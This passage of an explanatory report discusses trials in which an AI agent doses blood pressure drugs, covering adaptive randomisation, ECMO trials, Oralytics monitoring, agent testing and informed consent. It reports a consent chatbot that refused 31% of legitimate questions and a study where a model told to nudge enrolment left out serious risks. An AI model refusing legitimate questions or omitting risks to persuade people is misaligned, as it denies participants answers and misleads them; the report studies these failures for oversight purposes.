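| Fried | Only if the doctor finds the two treatments exactly balanced for each patient | Any preference, in either direction |
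| Freedman | Yes, if experts still disagree after seeing the forecast | Evidence that would convince every open-minded expert |
| Miller and Brody | Yes, if the question is valuable, the risks are acceptable and participants consent | Excessive risk or other exploitation |
| London | Yes, for people for whom a reasonable minority of experts would choose each treatment | No reasonable support for one of the treatments for that person |

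For Fried, the answer depends on the size of the possible benefit and harm as well as on the 75% forecast. If the agent would do as much good when it is better as harm when it is worse, a doctor who trusts the forecast has to choose the agent. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, because some people would fall and break a hip, the expected benefit and harm are equal (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). If the harm would be four times as large, the doctor has to choose usual dosing. The trial would be permissible only when the expected benefit and harm are exactly equal, so a slightly different estimate of the harm would make it impermissible.

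Freedman would probably allow the trial, since experts could reasonably disagree when there is a one in four chance that the agent is worse. Miller and Brody could allow it even if every expert preferred the agent, because 12 more weeks of usual dosing would expose most participants to little extra risk. London would allow it for many participants but exclude the 82-year-old who had fallen twice.

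For Freedman and London, assigning people to the agent may need more justification than assigning them to the usual doses, despite the forecast. Doctors have used the usual doses for years, but few specialists may be willing to say that daily dosing by software is the best care for anyone. Freedman allows for new treatments that experts do not yet support if some evidence suggests they may be better and a real disagreement is likely to follow. The framework by Eto and colleagues would require weeks of silent testing, in which the agent proposes doses that nobody acts on, and this testing could supply some of that evidence. If specialists review those proposals and none would want the agent to treat their own patients, the committee should refuse the trial, whatever the model predicts.

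## Letting an algorithm assign treatments during the trial

Experts who disagree when a trial starts may disagree less as its results come in. In the blood pressure trial, the last person to join has the same 50% chance of getting the AI agent as the first, whatever happened to the people in between. With response-adaptive randomisation, software still assigns each person by chance, but it shifts the odds towards the treatment that is doing better so far. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, and *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes it as apparently the first adaptive design, meaning one that changes during the trial by rules set in advance. The method is now very popular in machine learning but still rare in medicine.

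### Thompson sampling step by step

Suppose the sponsor used Thompson's method in the blood pressure trial, and counted a success when someone's blood pressure was under control at 12 weeks and they had not fainted and hurt themselves. Forty people have finished, with 14 successes among 20 in the agent's group and 10 among 20 on usual dosing. The software then works as follows:

1. It starts from the assumption that, before any results, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely in both groups. Statisticians call this a uniform prior.
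2. It updates the assumption with the results. The plausible success rates now follow a beta distribution, a curve set by the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. The agent's group has Beta(15, 7), with an average of 15/22, or 68%. Usual dosing has Beta(11, 11), with an average of 50%.
3. It draws one success rate at random from each curve and assigns the next person to the group with the higher draw. The agent's draw is higher about 90% of the time, so the next person has about a 90% chance of joining the agent's group.
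4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 as more people finish.

The odds can shift back. If eight of the next ten people to finish were in the agent's group and four of them succeeded, while the other two received usual dosing and both succeeded, the agent's share would fall from 90% to about 76%.

The evidence behind odds of 90% is also less decisive than it sounds. If the two treatments were equally good, a gap of four or more successes between groups of 20 would still occur about a quarter of the time. Many designs therefore cap the odds. If the odds of joining the agent's group were capped at 80%, about 20 of the next 100 people would get usual dosing instead of about 10.

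The cap mainly helps the trial give a reliable answer. It keeps enough people in the group that is behind to show if an early lead was luck. It also helps with the final analysis, where statisticians may weight people by how unlikely their assignment was. Someone who got usual dosing on a one in five chance would count as five people, but someone who got it on a one in 100 chance would count as 100, and a single odd result could distort the findings. *reBandit* (2024), which describes an algorithm for helping people use less cannabis, keeps all its probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 for this reason. But the cap also gives the next participant a higher chance of getting the treatment that looks worse, which is defensible only while experts still reasonably disagree about which is better.

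### The ECMO trials

The most debated use of adaptive assignment was in newborns with failing lungs. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, so that the lungs can rest. By the early 1980s, doctors had used ECMO on 40 babies over 2 kg who were close to death, and 28 survived. The surgeon Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted a randomised trial but did not want to withhold ECMO from half the babies.

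*Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes a trial that used a "randomized play-the-winner" rule. The rule assigned each baby's treatment as if by drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back. The urn started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. When a baby survived, the statisticians added a ball for the treatment that baby had received, and when a baby died, they added one for the other treatment. The trial would stop randomising once they had added ten balls of one kind.

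The first baby was assigned to ECMO and survived. The second was assigned to conventional care and died, which made the odds 3 to 1 in favour of ECMO. The next eight were all randomly assigned to ECMO and survived, and the team then treated two more babies with it. In total, all 11 babies on ECMO survived and the one on conventional care died. Survival meant leaving hospital, and three of the 11 children later died.

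A result this lopsided was quite likely if ECMO worked. After the second baby, the chance that the next eight would all draw ECMO, if each survived, was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 3/11, or 27%. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three pairs of balls.

They nevertheless concluded that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". Their calculation assumed that about 90% of such babies died on conventional care, but only one baby in the trial received that care, so the trial could hardly test the assumption. That baby was also the sickest in the study. In the debate that followed, doctors at another centre reported that all 15 of their babies with a similar lung condition had survived on a modified form of ordinary ventilation.

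Doctors at two Harvard hospitals decided that they needed another trial. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes how they assigned babies in equal proportions to ECMO or conventional care until four had died in either group, and then gave every baby the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional care died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The next 20 all received ECMO, and 19 survived. Both the Michigan and the Harvard teams asked parents for consent only after a baby had been assigned to ECMO. They wanted to spare the other parents distress, but as a result those parents did not know their baby was in a trial.

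The Harvard results showed why one conventionally treated baby had not been enough to judge conventional care. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 comparable babies at the two hospitals had died, so the team expected only 20% to survive on conventional care, but 60% did in the trial. ECMO still looked better, but by a smaller margin than the team had expected from the earlier deaths.

In a comment published with Ware's article, the statistician Donald Berry argued that the case for ECMO was already so strong in 1985 that assigning ten more babies to conventional care was unethical. Berry thought the old records deserved more weight than the new trial, and pointed out that the Michigan babies had generally been sicker than those at Harvard. He was right about which treatment was better. But relying on the old records would have led doctors to overestimate the benefit, and they needed a good estimate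 to decide which babies should have an operation that could cause bleeding in the brain.

Many doctors in Britain remained unconvinced. *UK Collaborative Randomized Trial of Neonatal Extracorporeal Membrane-Oxygenation* (Field, 1996) reports a trial at 55 hospitals that assigned 185 babies either to a specialist centre for possible ECMO or to continued conventional care. The organisers stopped the trial early, on the data monitoring board's advice, because ECMO had a clear advantage. One extra baby survived for every three or four sent to a specialist centre.

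| Trial | How babies were assigned | Deaths on conventional care | Deaths on ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Odds changed after each result | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Harvard, 1989, first part | Equal odds until four deaths in one group | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Harvard, 1989, second part | Everyone to ECMO | None treated | 1 of 20 |
| Britain, 1996 | Equal odds throughout | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

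The Michigan design spared babies in its own trial, but the two later trials assigned 102 more to conventional care, and 58 of them died. It would be unfair to blame the design for all of these deaths, because many of the British babies would have received conventional care without a trial, and the British team also wanted to know whether survivors would be disabled. But *Our study 20 years on* (Macrae and Field, 2016) says that the poor quality of the two American trials held back the wider use of ECMO. Ware calculated that an ordinary trial with ten babies in each group would have been large enough to detect the difference the Harvard team expected. Bartlett's team treated 12 babies in all, so a few more on conventional care might have convinced other hospitals years earlier.

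### The case for adaptive assignment and the objections

The main argument for adaptive assignment is that more participants get the better treatment. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports simulations of a 200-person trial in which one treatment works for 25% of people and the other for 35%. Assigning treatments with equal odds produced an average of 60 successes, and Thompson sampling produced 65. Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 70, so Thompson sampling achieved half of the possible gain. In a trial of 654 people, it achieved almost three-quarters.

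Some simulated trials went much worse than the averages suggest. In the 200-person simulations, Thompson sampling had a 14% chance of assigning over 20 more people to the worse treatment than to the better one, compared with 7% for a coin toss. In about one simulated trial in 40, at least 191 of the 200 people got the worse treatment, because early bad luck made the better one look poor and the software then rarely assigned it again. These risks shrink when the trial is larger or the difference between treatments is greater. More cautious rules almost eliminated them, but produced only about one extra success.

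Adaptive assignment can also weaken the evidence, since a small comparison group makes it harder to detect a real difference. This is a serious problem with Thompson sampling, but some other rules keep the trial's statistical power while modestly reducing the number of failures.

Another difficulty is drift, a change in the participants or their care during the trial. For example, blood pressure tends to be lower in warm weather. Suppose 100 people join in winter, with equal odds of being assigned to the agent or to usual dosing, and treatment succeeds for half of each group. Another 100 join in summer, when the odds are 80 to 20 in the agent's favour, and treatment succeeds for 70% of each group. The two treatments worked equally well in each season, but overall the agent succeeded for 81 of 130 people (62%) and usual dosing for 39 of 70 (56%). The agent looks better only because a larger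 share of its participants joined in summer.

Statisticians can correct for this drift by comparing people who joined at about the same time, though this usually reduces statistical power. One set of simulations without a correction used 100 patients, two equally good treatments, and an assignment rule designed to benefit participants. When nothing drifted, 5% of trials wrongly showed a difference between the treatments, compared with almost 25% when the success rate on the standard treatment climbed by 24 percentage points during the trial. Drift that large is unusual, though it is more likely in an epidemic or a trial that lasts for years.

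Early and late participants are also treated unequally. In the Michigan trial, the first baby had a one in two chance of conventional care and the tenth had a one in 11 chance, because the tenth benefited from what doctors had learned from the first nine. The inequality seems acceptable when patients cannot choose when they fall ill. In a trial of a long-term condition, however, well-informed patients could wait for better odds while others go first. Ware also objects that a long adaptive trial keeps assigning a few patients to a treatment that already looks inferior. If the evidence justifies odds of 10 to 1, it may justify stopping randomisation.

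The blood pressure trial should keep its equal odds. Each result takes 12 weeks, so if the investigators recruited eight people a week, 96 would have joined before the first result arrived. If they recruited all 400 within 12 weeks, the software would have no results to use until everyone had been assigned. Adaptive assignment makes more sense when results come quickly and the worse treatment can kill, provided the rule guarantees a reasonable number of people in each group. I-SPY 2, a cancer trial, and REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia trial that later included COVID-19 patients, have both used it as part of larger designs.

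### Oralytics, an algorithm inside the treatment

An algorithm can also adapt the treatment itself, as the blood pressure agent does when it reconsiders each dose. Oralytics, a well-documented example from a real trial, uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, measures the results and gradually favours the actions that work. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles.

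Each patient received an electric toothbrush with sensors and a phone app. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send a message encouraging them to brush well. It used a form of Thompson sampling based on the time of day, how well the patient had brushed over the past week, how many messages they had recently received and whether they had opened the app the day before. It scored each decision by the quality of the brushing that followed, minus a penalty for sending too many messages. Every Sunday it updated its estimates using pooled data from all patients, because 140 decisions per patient were too few to learn much about each one separately.

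Because NIH funded the trial, the researchers had to register the design in advance, including the algorithm. They could not know what the algorithm would decide in week 20, but they fixed its formula, the information it could use and the weekly update schedule. They had developed these with data from 32 people in an earlier study, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), and then ran a pilot with ten patients. An ethics committee can review such an algorithm without requiring an amendment for each weekly update, because the rule for making changes stays the same.

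Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain how the team watched the algorithm. They set upper and lower limits on the number of messages, and staff checked each patient's count every day. They also sorted possible faults into three levels:

- Red faults harm the participant's experience or the scientific value of the data, for example by sending far too many messages. The engineers get an immediate email and must act at once.
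- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, for example because sensor data is missing. The engineers also get an email but have more time.
- Green faults matter mainly for the later analysis, so staff must record them.

The team also planned for technical failures. Every morning the software prepared a schedule for the next 70 days, so that each phone would have one to follow if the connection failed.

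| What went wrong | Patients affected | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's servers went down for two days in November and two in January | 23, then 24 | Phones followed the last schedule they had received |
| The software could not read its database on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | The software chose each message with a 50% chance |
| Data from the app was missing on eight days | 1 each day | The software stored the incomplete data but did not learn from it |

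These fallbacks let the trial continue without improvised changes, but the monitoring had a gap. The team reported in spring 2024 that the algorithm had caused no red faults. This was true of the algorithm itself, but another part of the system had sent blank schedules to some patients' phones because it did not wait long enough for the algorithm's reply. Staff noticed on their dashboard that few patients had messages scheduled. The team classed this as a green fault, although those patients were not getting the intervention. A separate engineering error made the data of seven of the 79 patients unusable. The sponsor needs to monitor the whole system because participants depend on all of it.

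Trella and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had learned anything by comparing its estimates with simulations in which messages had no effect in a given situation. They found good evidence that it had learned to send a message in the evening to people who had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app. In another situation, what looked like learning was probably luck. The paper does not report whether Oralytics improved patients' brushing overall. The team planned a second, randomised phase for 2025.

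Later work on the trial's data found a weakness in how the system timed its messages, which it scheduled an hour before the brushing times patients had given at the start. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) points out that these times can drift from patients' actual habits, so a message can arrive at the wrong time even if the algorithm works perfectly. *SigmaScheduling* (2025), which tests a way to adjust the timing, had to exclude three patients whose data was corrupted because they had given brushing times between midnight and 4 a.m. Developers of a dosing agent should expect similar problems with patients who take their tablets after midnight.

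Researchers have used similar algorithms to encourage exercise, manage weight and help people take their medicines. An unnecessary dose increase can make someone faint, which is much worse than the nuisance of an unnecessary message about brushing. The Oralytics fallbacks would therefore be dangerous in the blood pressure trial. A dose should not be chosen at random because a database is down, or raised on a schedule that software prepared before the patient became dizzy. If the agent fails, it should make no more changes, and the trial doctor should return the participant to usual dosing.

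### An agent with no written rule

The Oralytics team saved the information the algorithm used, the probability behind each decision, the code version and the seeds (starting numbers) for the random draws. Another researcher can use these to recompute any decision and check that the software followed the registered formula.

A language model that considers each patient afresh has no such formula. An instruction such as "raise the dose cautiously" does not specify the dose, and the model may give different answers to the same case, as one model in Fezzi's tests often did. Its probability of choosing each dose is also unknown, so statisticians cannot reweight its decisions as they can with Thompson sampling. The sponsor should leave random assignment to simple software that follows a written rule, rather than to the model.

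The sponsor must also record much more, because nobody can reconstruct the agent's decisions later. For every decision, the log should contain:

- everything the agent received, including readings, medical records and earlier messages, with times
- the exact model version, settings and instructions
- every tool or database the agent used and what came back
- the dose it proposed and the reasons it gave
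- whether the limiting software or the trial doctor blocked or changed the proposal
- the dose the participant was told to take and, if known, the dose they took
- any fault and the fallback that followed

The agent's stated reasons can help a doctor spot a misread record, but they may not be what actually produced the decision. The sponsor should therefore also test what the agent does. Before the trial, the tests should cover:

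- **Repeats.** Testers give the agent the same case 20 times and count how often the dose changes.
- **Irrelevant changes.** They alter the patient's name or the wording of a note, neither of which should affect the dose.
- **Bad data.** They leave out readings, enter 153 as 135, or mix in readings from another member of the household.
- **Breakdowns.** They switch off the agent or its database for two days and check that every participant returns safely to usual dosing.
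- **Whole courses of treatment.** They run the agent on 200 simulated patients for 12 weeks to find harmful sequences of doses that each look reasonable.

Even if the agent makes no dangerous proposal in 1,000 varied test cases, its true error rate could be about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of cases. That would mean about 50 dangerous proposals over the trial's 16,800 dosing decisions. The approved limits and the doctor's check on increases should stop many of them, but a needless reduction would get through because the agent can lower doses without approval. The sponsor should either test many more cases or have the doctor review reductions as well.

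Testing has to continue during the trial, because a supplier might change the model without telling anyone. Every morning, before the agent receives real patient data, the software could give it the same 50 invented cases and compare its answers with those from before the trial. Some variation is normal, and the repeat tests would show how much. If the answers varied more than that, the software should suspend the agent and alert the trial doctor.

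## Informed consent

Testing and approved limits reduce the risk that an AI agent will give someone a dangerous dose, but some risk remains, and each person invited into the trial has to decide whether to accept it. Valid consent requires information, understanding and free choice, and any one of these can be missing even when the other two are present. For example, someone may sign a complete form without understanding it, or understand it but sign because they are afraid of annoying their doctor.

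The consent requirements of the Common Rule are in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). The investigator must tell people what a reasonable person would want to know, in language they can understand, and must begin with a short summary of the main reasons for and against joining. The FDA has proposed adding the same opening summary to its own rules, according to Clinical Leader (2024). The investigator must also explain:

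- that this is research, what it is for, how long it lasts, what will happen and which procedures are experimental
- the foreseeable risks and discomforts
- the benefits that participants or others can reasonably expect
- other treatments that might suit the person better
- how far their records will stay confidential
- whether they can get compensation or treatment if they are injured, when the risk is more than minimal
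- whom to contact with questions or after an injury
- that they may refuse or leave at any time without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to
- whether researchers may reuse their data or samples with the names removed

Researchers may not use the consent form to ask people to give up legal rights, such as the right to sue for negligence. Where relevant, the form must also include instructions for leaving the study in an orderly way and a promise to tell participants about new findings that might change their minds about taking part.

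### Therapeutic misconception

Therapeutic misconception is the mistaken belief that a study exists for one's own benefit. A participant might assume that the investigator chose their group because it suited them, or that staff will adjust the treatment to their needs as an ordinary doctor would. *Therapeutic Misconception in Clinical Research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Grisso, 2004) reports interviews with 225 people in 44 trials, about 62% of whom were judged to have some form of it. The figure depends on the definition, since some people who overestimate their chances of benefiting may be expressing hope rather than confusion.

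An AI agent makes the misconception harder to correct. In many trials, staff can explain that the protocol sets the dose and nobody will tailor it to the participant. In the blood pressure trial, the agent responds to each person's readings every day, so participants could easily conclude that the whole trial is built around them. But they are assigned to the agent or not at random, and the sponsor chose 12 weeks because that is long enough to answer its research question.

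### What to tell people about the AI

The federal list does not mention AI, but dosing by an AI agent is an experimental procedure, so the investigator must describe it. A reasonable person would probably also want to know about it. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a US survey in which more than 80% of people wanted to be told whenever AI was used in their health care.

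The consent form should state which decisions the AI agent makes alone, who can overrule it, and whether that person acts before or after the participant takes the dose. "Your care will be supported by AI" would not be enough. In the blood pressure trial, a doctor checks every dose increase beforehand but may see a reduction only afterwards. The form should also state whether the software will stay the same, learn from participants' results or receive updates from its maker.

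People also need to know what information the system reads and who keeps it. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a tool for adding language models to online experiments, which stores every message exactly as typed and passes it to the company that provides the model. A participant who tells the blood pressure app that they drink heavily may think only the trial doctor will see it.

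Finally, the consent form needs a telephone number that a person answers, because a chatbot that can only pass on messages is not enough for a participant who has just fainted.

### Consent forms in registered AI trials

Su and colleagues searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, in June 2025 and found 114 trials that involved AI and had a public consent form. They measured the forms' length and reading difficulty and compared them with disclosure standards from the World Health Organization and NIH. They also scored each trial from 1 to 3 on the AI's autonomy, its departure from standard care, its direct contact with patients and the possible clinical harm. The median total was 5, one point above the minimum, and only three trials counted as high-risk.

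| What the form did | Forms, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Did not disclose the type or use of AI | 66 (58%) |
| Did not mention risks at all | 21 (18%) |
| Said there were no additional risks | 42 (37%) |
| Was both short and readable enough | 16 (14%) |
| Included a visual aid | 13 (11%) |
| Gave no emergency contact | 15 (13%) |
| Did not say what happens to data after someone leaves | 51 (45%) |
| Let people choose what happens to that data | 4 (4%) |

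The researchers often knew how to describe the AI, because they had done so in the trial registry. Sixty-six consent forms left out the AI method, but only 34 registry entries did, so at least 32 trials described it in the registry but not to participants.

A consent form counted as short enough if it had under 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading, and as readable enough if it scored below 13 on the SMOG index. The index estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the number of words with three or more syllables. A text with about three such words per sentence scores 13. For high-risk trials, Su and colleagues recommend a maximum score of 10, or about one and a half such words per sentence. They also write that riskier trials tended to have forms that were harder to read, but their statistical test found no significant relationship.

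The public forms may differ from the ones participants signed, and staff may have explained the AI aloud. The study did not test what anyone understood. It also provides little evidence about agents, since only two trials reported using a large language model. But an agent that changes someone's dose is harder to explain than software that reads a scan, so forms for agent trials could easily be worse.

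### AI that conducts the consent conversation

Consent usually involves a conversation as well as a form. *Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) points out that ethics committees approve the documents but leave the conversation largely to the investigator. A chatbot could hold that conversation at any hour and in several languages, ask people to explain the trial in their own words, and produce a transcript. Language models can also help in smaller ways, such as writing glossaries. *Large Language Models in Informed Consent* (Bierer, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven such uses and identifies invented facts, omissions and demographic bias as the main failures.

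There is good evidence that AI can make consent documents easier to read. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that using AI to generate documents lowered the school grade needed to understand them by 10 to 47%. Most of the chatbots' answers to patients were still above the recommended eighth-grade reading level. In one study, though, asking ChatGPT to simplify its answers lowered them from grade 12 to between grades 7 and 8.

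In some randomised trials in the review, patients who used an AI tool understood the risks of a procedure better than those who only talked to a doctor. Before vasectomies, clinicians rated patients' understanding at 8.8 with AI and 6.7 without it, though they did not test the patients directly. Consultations with AI were also about three minutes shorter. All of these patients were consenting to medical care, so nobody had to explain random assignment to them or correct a therapeutic misconception.

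There is less evidence on consent to research. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which over 80% of people reported better understanding and more interest after reading GPT-4's summaries of consent forms for cancer trials. People are poor judges of their own understanding, and more interest could mean that the summaries made the trials sound better than they were. The University of California, Los Angeles, plans to give comprehension quizzes in a study of about 230 people, according to FindATrial's *Using AI to simplify informed consent forms*.

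A consent chatbot must also recognise questions it should not answer, such as "Would you join if you were me?" *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026) presents a chatbot that answers from approved documents and screens out unsuitable questions. In a test with 36 legitimate questions and 100 unsuitable ones, it refused 97% of the unsuitable questions but answered only 69% of the legitimate ones. It even avoided giving exact payment figures when asked. GPT-4, given the consent form but no screening, answered all the legitimate questions but refused only 90% of the unsuitable ones.

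Neither error is acceptable in the blood pressure trial if the chatbot is a person's only source of answers. If a nurse takes over whenever the chatbot refuses, a cautious chatbot is the better choice. Giorgi and colleagues intended RESPECT as a supplement. Only five people rated its answers, all of them research staff rather than participants.

Ethics committees cannot approve each of a chatbot's answers in advance, because it writes them on the spot. Allen and colleagues suggest showing everyone the required information as fixed text on screen and using the chatbot only to expand on it. They would hold the researcher fully accountable for what the chatbot says. The researcher should also talk to each person before they sign, since a chatbot may miss the hesitation of someone whose spouse is pressing them to join.

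### A chatbot rewarded for recruitment

Sponsors want consent chatbots partly because trials struggle to recruit. If a vendor repeatedly adjusts its chatbot to get more people to sign the consent form, it will keep any wording that works, including wording that works by drawing attention away from a risk. This can happen even if nobody intends it and every sentence is true.

Rudra and colleagues (2026) tried to make such influence visible in *Algorithmic nudging for clinical trial participation*, which TU Braunschweig's *New paper* summarises. They asked ChatGPT-5 to write three consent texts for an early cancer trial: a standard one, a strictly neutral one and one that subtly nudged people to join. The nudged text emphasised close monitoring and the value of contributing to science. It left out the risks of bleeding and QT prolongation (a potentially dangerous change in the heart's electrical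 rhythm), which both other texts mentioned. Omitting serious risks is also a failure to inform, although the researchers describe the nudge as a shift in language that changed no facts.

The study covered one trial and three texts. It shows that a model will nudge people towards enrolling when researchers tell it to. Rewarding a model for enrolment seems likely to produce the same behaviour, but the study does not show this.

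It is less clear whether such texts persuade many people. In *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting* (Chuan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), 440 people read either hospitals' standard answers about clinical trials or answers by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to encourage participation and stay within 50 words. Attitudes improved very slightly more with GPT-4o, but 16% of its readers became willing to join a trial, compared with 18% of those who read the standard answers. *Messaging modality and content for recruitment of research participants* (Gouda and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of recruitment messages, found that content made no significant difference overall.

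GPT-4o shifted attitudes more among Black participants, people over 65 and those with the strongest fear of unknown side effects. Chuan and colleagues welcome this because trials often include too few older and Black people. The result for over-65s comes from only 21 people, but if it is real, it is also a reason for caution. Older people are among those most likely to be badly hurt if they faint, and a short answer written to encourage them may not give them a good reason to be less afraid. A chatbot that adapts to each person over a long conversation might also be more persuasive than a fixed page. In the Zurich experiment, AI comments were more persuasive than human ones.

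*Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* argues that some influence can be acceptable if researchers disclose it to the ethics committee. Allen and colleagues add that human recruiters persuade people too, and that a chatbot's transcripts let someone check what it said. This is an advantage only if someone reads them. A chatbot also repeats the same bias to every participant, whereas an overeager human recruiter talks to only some of them.

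No published trial appears to have measured how an AI-led consent conversation affects actual enrolment in medical research. Until one does, sponsors should not reward a chatbot or its vendor for obtaining signatures. Rudra and colleagues recommend making neutrality the default, banning instructions that favour recruitment and having outsiders examine how developers tune the model. The committee should also see the chatbot's full instructions and compare enrolment with comprehension scores. If more people join after the chatbot is introduced but understand no more than before, it may be persuading rather than informing them.

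### Consent to a plan that may change

People cannot consent in detail to decisions that nobody has made yet. One answer is broad consent, in which they agree in advance to a general type of research. This saves researchers from contacting thousands of people each time they want to study stored blood samples in a new way. But the Common Rule allows broad consent in place of ordinary consent only for storing and reusing identifiable data and samples, so it cannot cover doses chosen later. The University of California, Irvine, does not use broad consent, according to its *Required Elements Of Informed Consent*.

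In staged consent, investigators ask participants for consent again at set points. Participants in the blood pressure trial could first agree to a few weeks of silent testing, then decide about real dosing once staff can tell them how often the agent made mistakes. They would know much more by the time they took the greater risk. However, some would leave between stages, which could make the remaining group unrepresentative, and others might stay because they felt committed.

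Fresh consent means asking participants for consent again when something important changes. It interrupts them only when they have a new decision to make. Its weakness is that someone must judge which changes are important, so the protocol should list those changes before the trial starts.

When an AI agent chooses doses, participants should consent to the approved limits at the start, and again if the sponsor wants to exceed them. Asking for consent to every dose would be pointless, because few people would keep reading the requests carefully. If an algorithm learns by a fixed rule, like the one in Oralytics, participants don't need to consent again to each weekly update, provided researchers explained in the consent form that it would learn from everyone's results.

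### Leaving the trial

All 114 forms in the study by Su and colleagues stated that people could withdraw. Leaving a trial should not mean stopping treatment abruptly, because suddenly stopping some blood pressure drugs can make blood pressure rise sharply. A doctor should choose the next dose and arrange ordinary care. People who want only the agent removed from their care could return to usual dosing and still have their blood pressure measured at 12 weeks.

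When a participant withdraws, the software has to stop as well. A dosing app that stores a schedule on each phone, as Oralytics did, could keep sending dose instructions after the person has left, so staff need to cancel anything stored on the phone and end the agent's access to the medical record.

Participants who leave a trial cannot always withdraw their data. Of the consent forms that Su and colleagues studied, 30 promised to destroy the data of participants who left, and 29 said that researchers would keep using it. Under FDA guidance, sponsors of drug and device trials should keep data collected before someone leaves. If ten people in the agent's group fainted, left and had their data deleted, the agent would look safer than it was, so sponsors of these trials should not promise deletion. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo,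 Schaller and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU data protection law requires that people can revoke consent without disadvantage. Sponsors of trials in Europe therefore need separate advice on what data they may keep.

If a participant withdraws after the sponsor has used their data to update a model, deleting the records does not undo the update. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data, which may be too expensive if the model is large. For a simple algorithm like Oralytics, the team could repeat the calculations without the data, but other participants would already have received messages based on that person's data.

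The sponsor can avoid most problems with removing participants' data from a trained model by not training any model on that data during the trial. It can ask separately for permission to train later versions on the data, let people refuse and still take part in the trial, and tell them the date after which removing their data may be impossible.

### Consent in the blood pressure trial

The sponsor could add these paragraphs to the usual form:

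> A computer will place you in one of two groups by chance, like tossing a coin. In one group, doctors choose the dose of your blood pressure drug in the usual way. In the other, an AI program chooses it every day. We are running this trial because we do not know which way is better. The trial may not help you. If your dose is too high, you could faint and get hurt. If it is too low, your blood pressure could stay high. The program can make mistakes. It can lower your dose or keep it the same without anyone's approval, but a trial doctor must agree before your dose goes up. The doctor can also change any dose or switch the program off. The program reads your health record, your home readings and everything you type in the app. We will keep copies for ten years. The firm that makes the program is not allowed to use them to train its AI. We plan to use the same version of the program throughout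 the trial. If we have to change it, we will tell you and ask if you still want to take part before the new version chooses your dose. You can speak to a nurse or doctor at any hour by calling the number on your trial card. You can leave the trial whenever you like and still get the same care. We ask that you call us first, because stopping your tablets all at once could harm you.

These paragraphs score about 6 on the SMOG index, though the full form would probably score higher. A low score does not show that anyone has understood them. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), Ma, Majumdar and colleagues gave 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's app and then a six-question quiz. Among parents who were allowed to consent whatever their score, 97.3% of those who got fewer than five answers right agreed to the policy. Parents may read a medical form more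 carefully than a privacy policy, but the sponsor should not assume this.

A member of staff should therefore ask everyone five questions before they sign, and let them answer in their own words.

| Question | What a correct answer includes |
|---|---|
| Why are we doing this trial? | To find out which way of choosing doses is better, not to give you the best one |
| How will we decide which group you join? | By chance |
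| If you are in the AI group, when does a doctor have to agree to a new dose? | Before it goes up, but not before it goes down |
| You feel faint on a Sunday night. What do you do? | Call the number on the card, and do not wait for the app |
| What should you do if you want to leave? | Call first and do not suddenly stop the tablets; your care will continue |

The pass mark should be five out of five, because any of these misunderstandings could mislead or injure someone. When Ma and colleagues let people review the policy and retake the quiz, 66.4% improved their score. Some may have remembered the questions, so staff should explain a wrong answer and then ask about it in different words, and should not enrol anyone who still cannot answer. They should offer to read the form aloud or provide an interpreter, so that the test does not exclude people who understand the trial but read poorly.

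The protocol would also list what happens when something changes:

| Event | What the investigator does |
|---|---|
| The sponsor changes the model or the instructions that affect dosing | Asks the agent's group for fresh consent |
| The sponsor wants wider limits, such as seven days between increases instead of 14 | Asks the agent's group for fresh consent |
| New evidence shows that fainting is more common or more serious than the form said | Tells everyone promptly and asks those at risk whether they want to continue |
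| Another company would receive participants' data, or the sponsor wants to train a model on them | Asks everyone affected for separate consent, which they can refuse without leaving |
| A participant loses the ability to decide, for example after a stroke | Stops the agent's dosing for that person and asks their legal representative about the rest of the trial |
| The sponsor corrects a spelling mistake in the app | Nothing |

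The investigator would ask for new consent only after the committee had approved the change. Anyone who had not replied by the time the change took effect would go back to usual dosing, because not replying does not count as consent.

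## Stopping rules

A stopping rule can end a trial for every participant, not only for those who choose to withdraw. A sponsor may stop a trial because the treatment clearly works, because the trial is unlikely to show anything, or because it is hurting people, and each reason calls for a different amount of evidence.

### Why the rule comes before the data

Statisticians usually call a difference between two groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. This limits the chance of a false positive to 5% only if they test once, at the end of the trial. If they test at five equally spaced points and stop at the first significant difference, that chance rises to about 14%.

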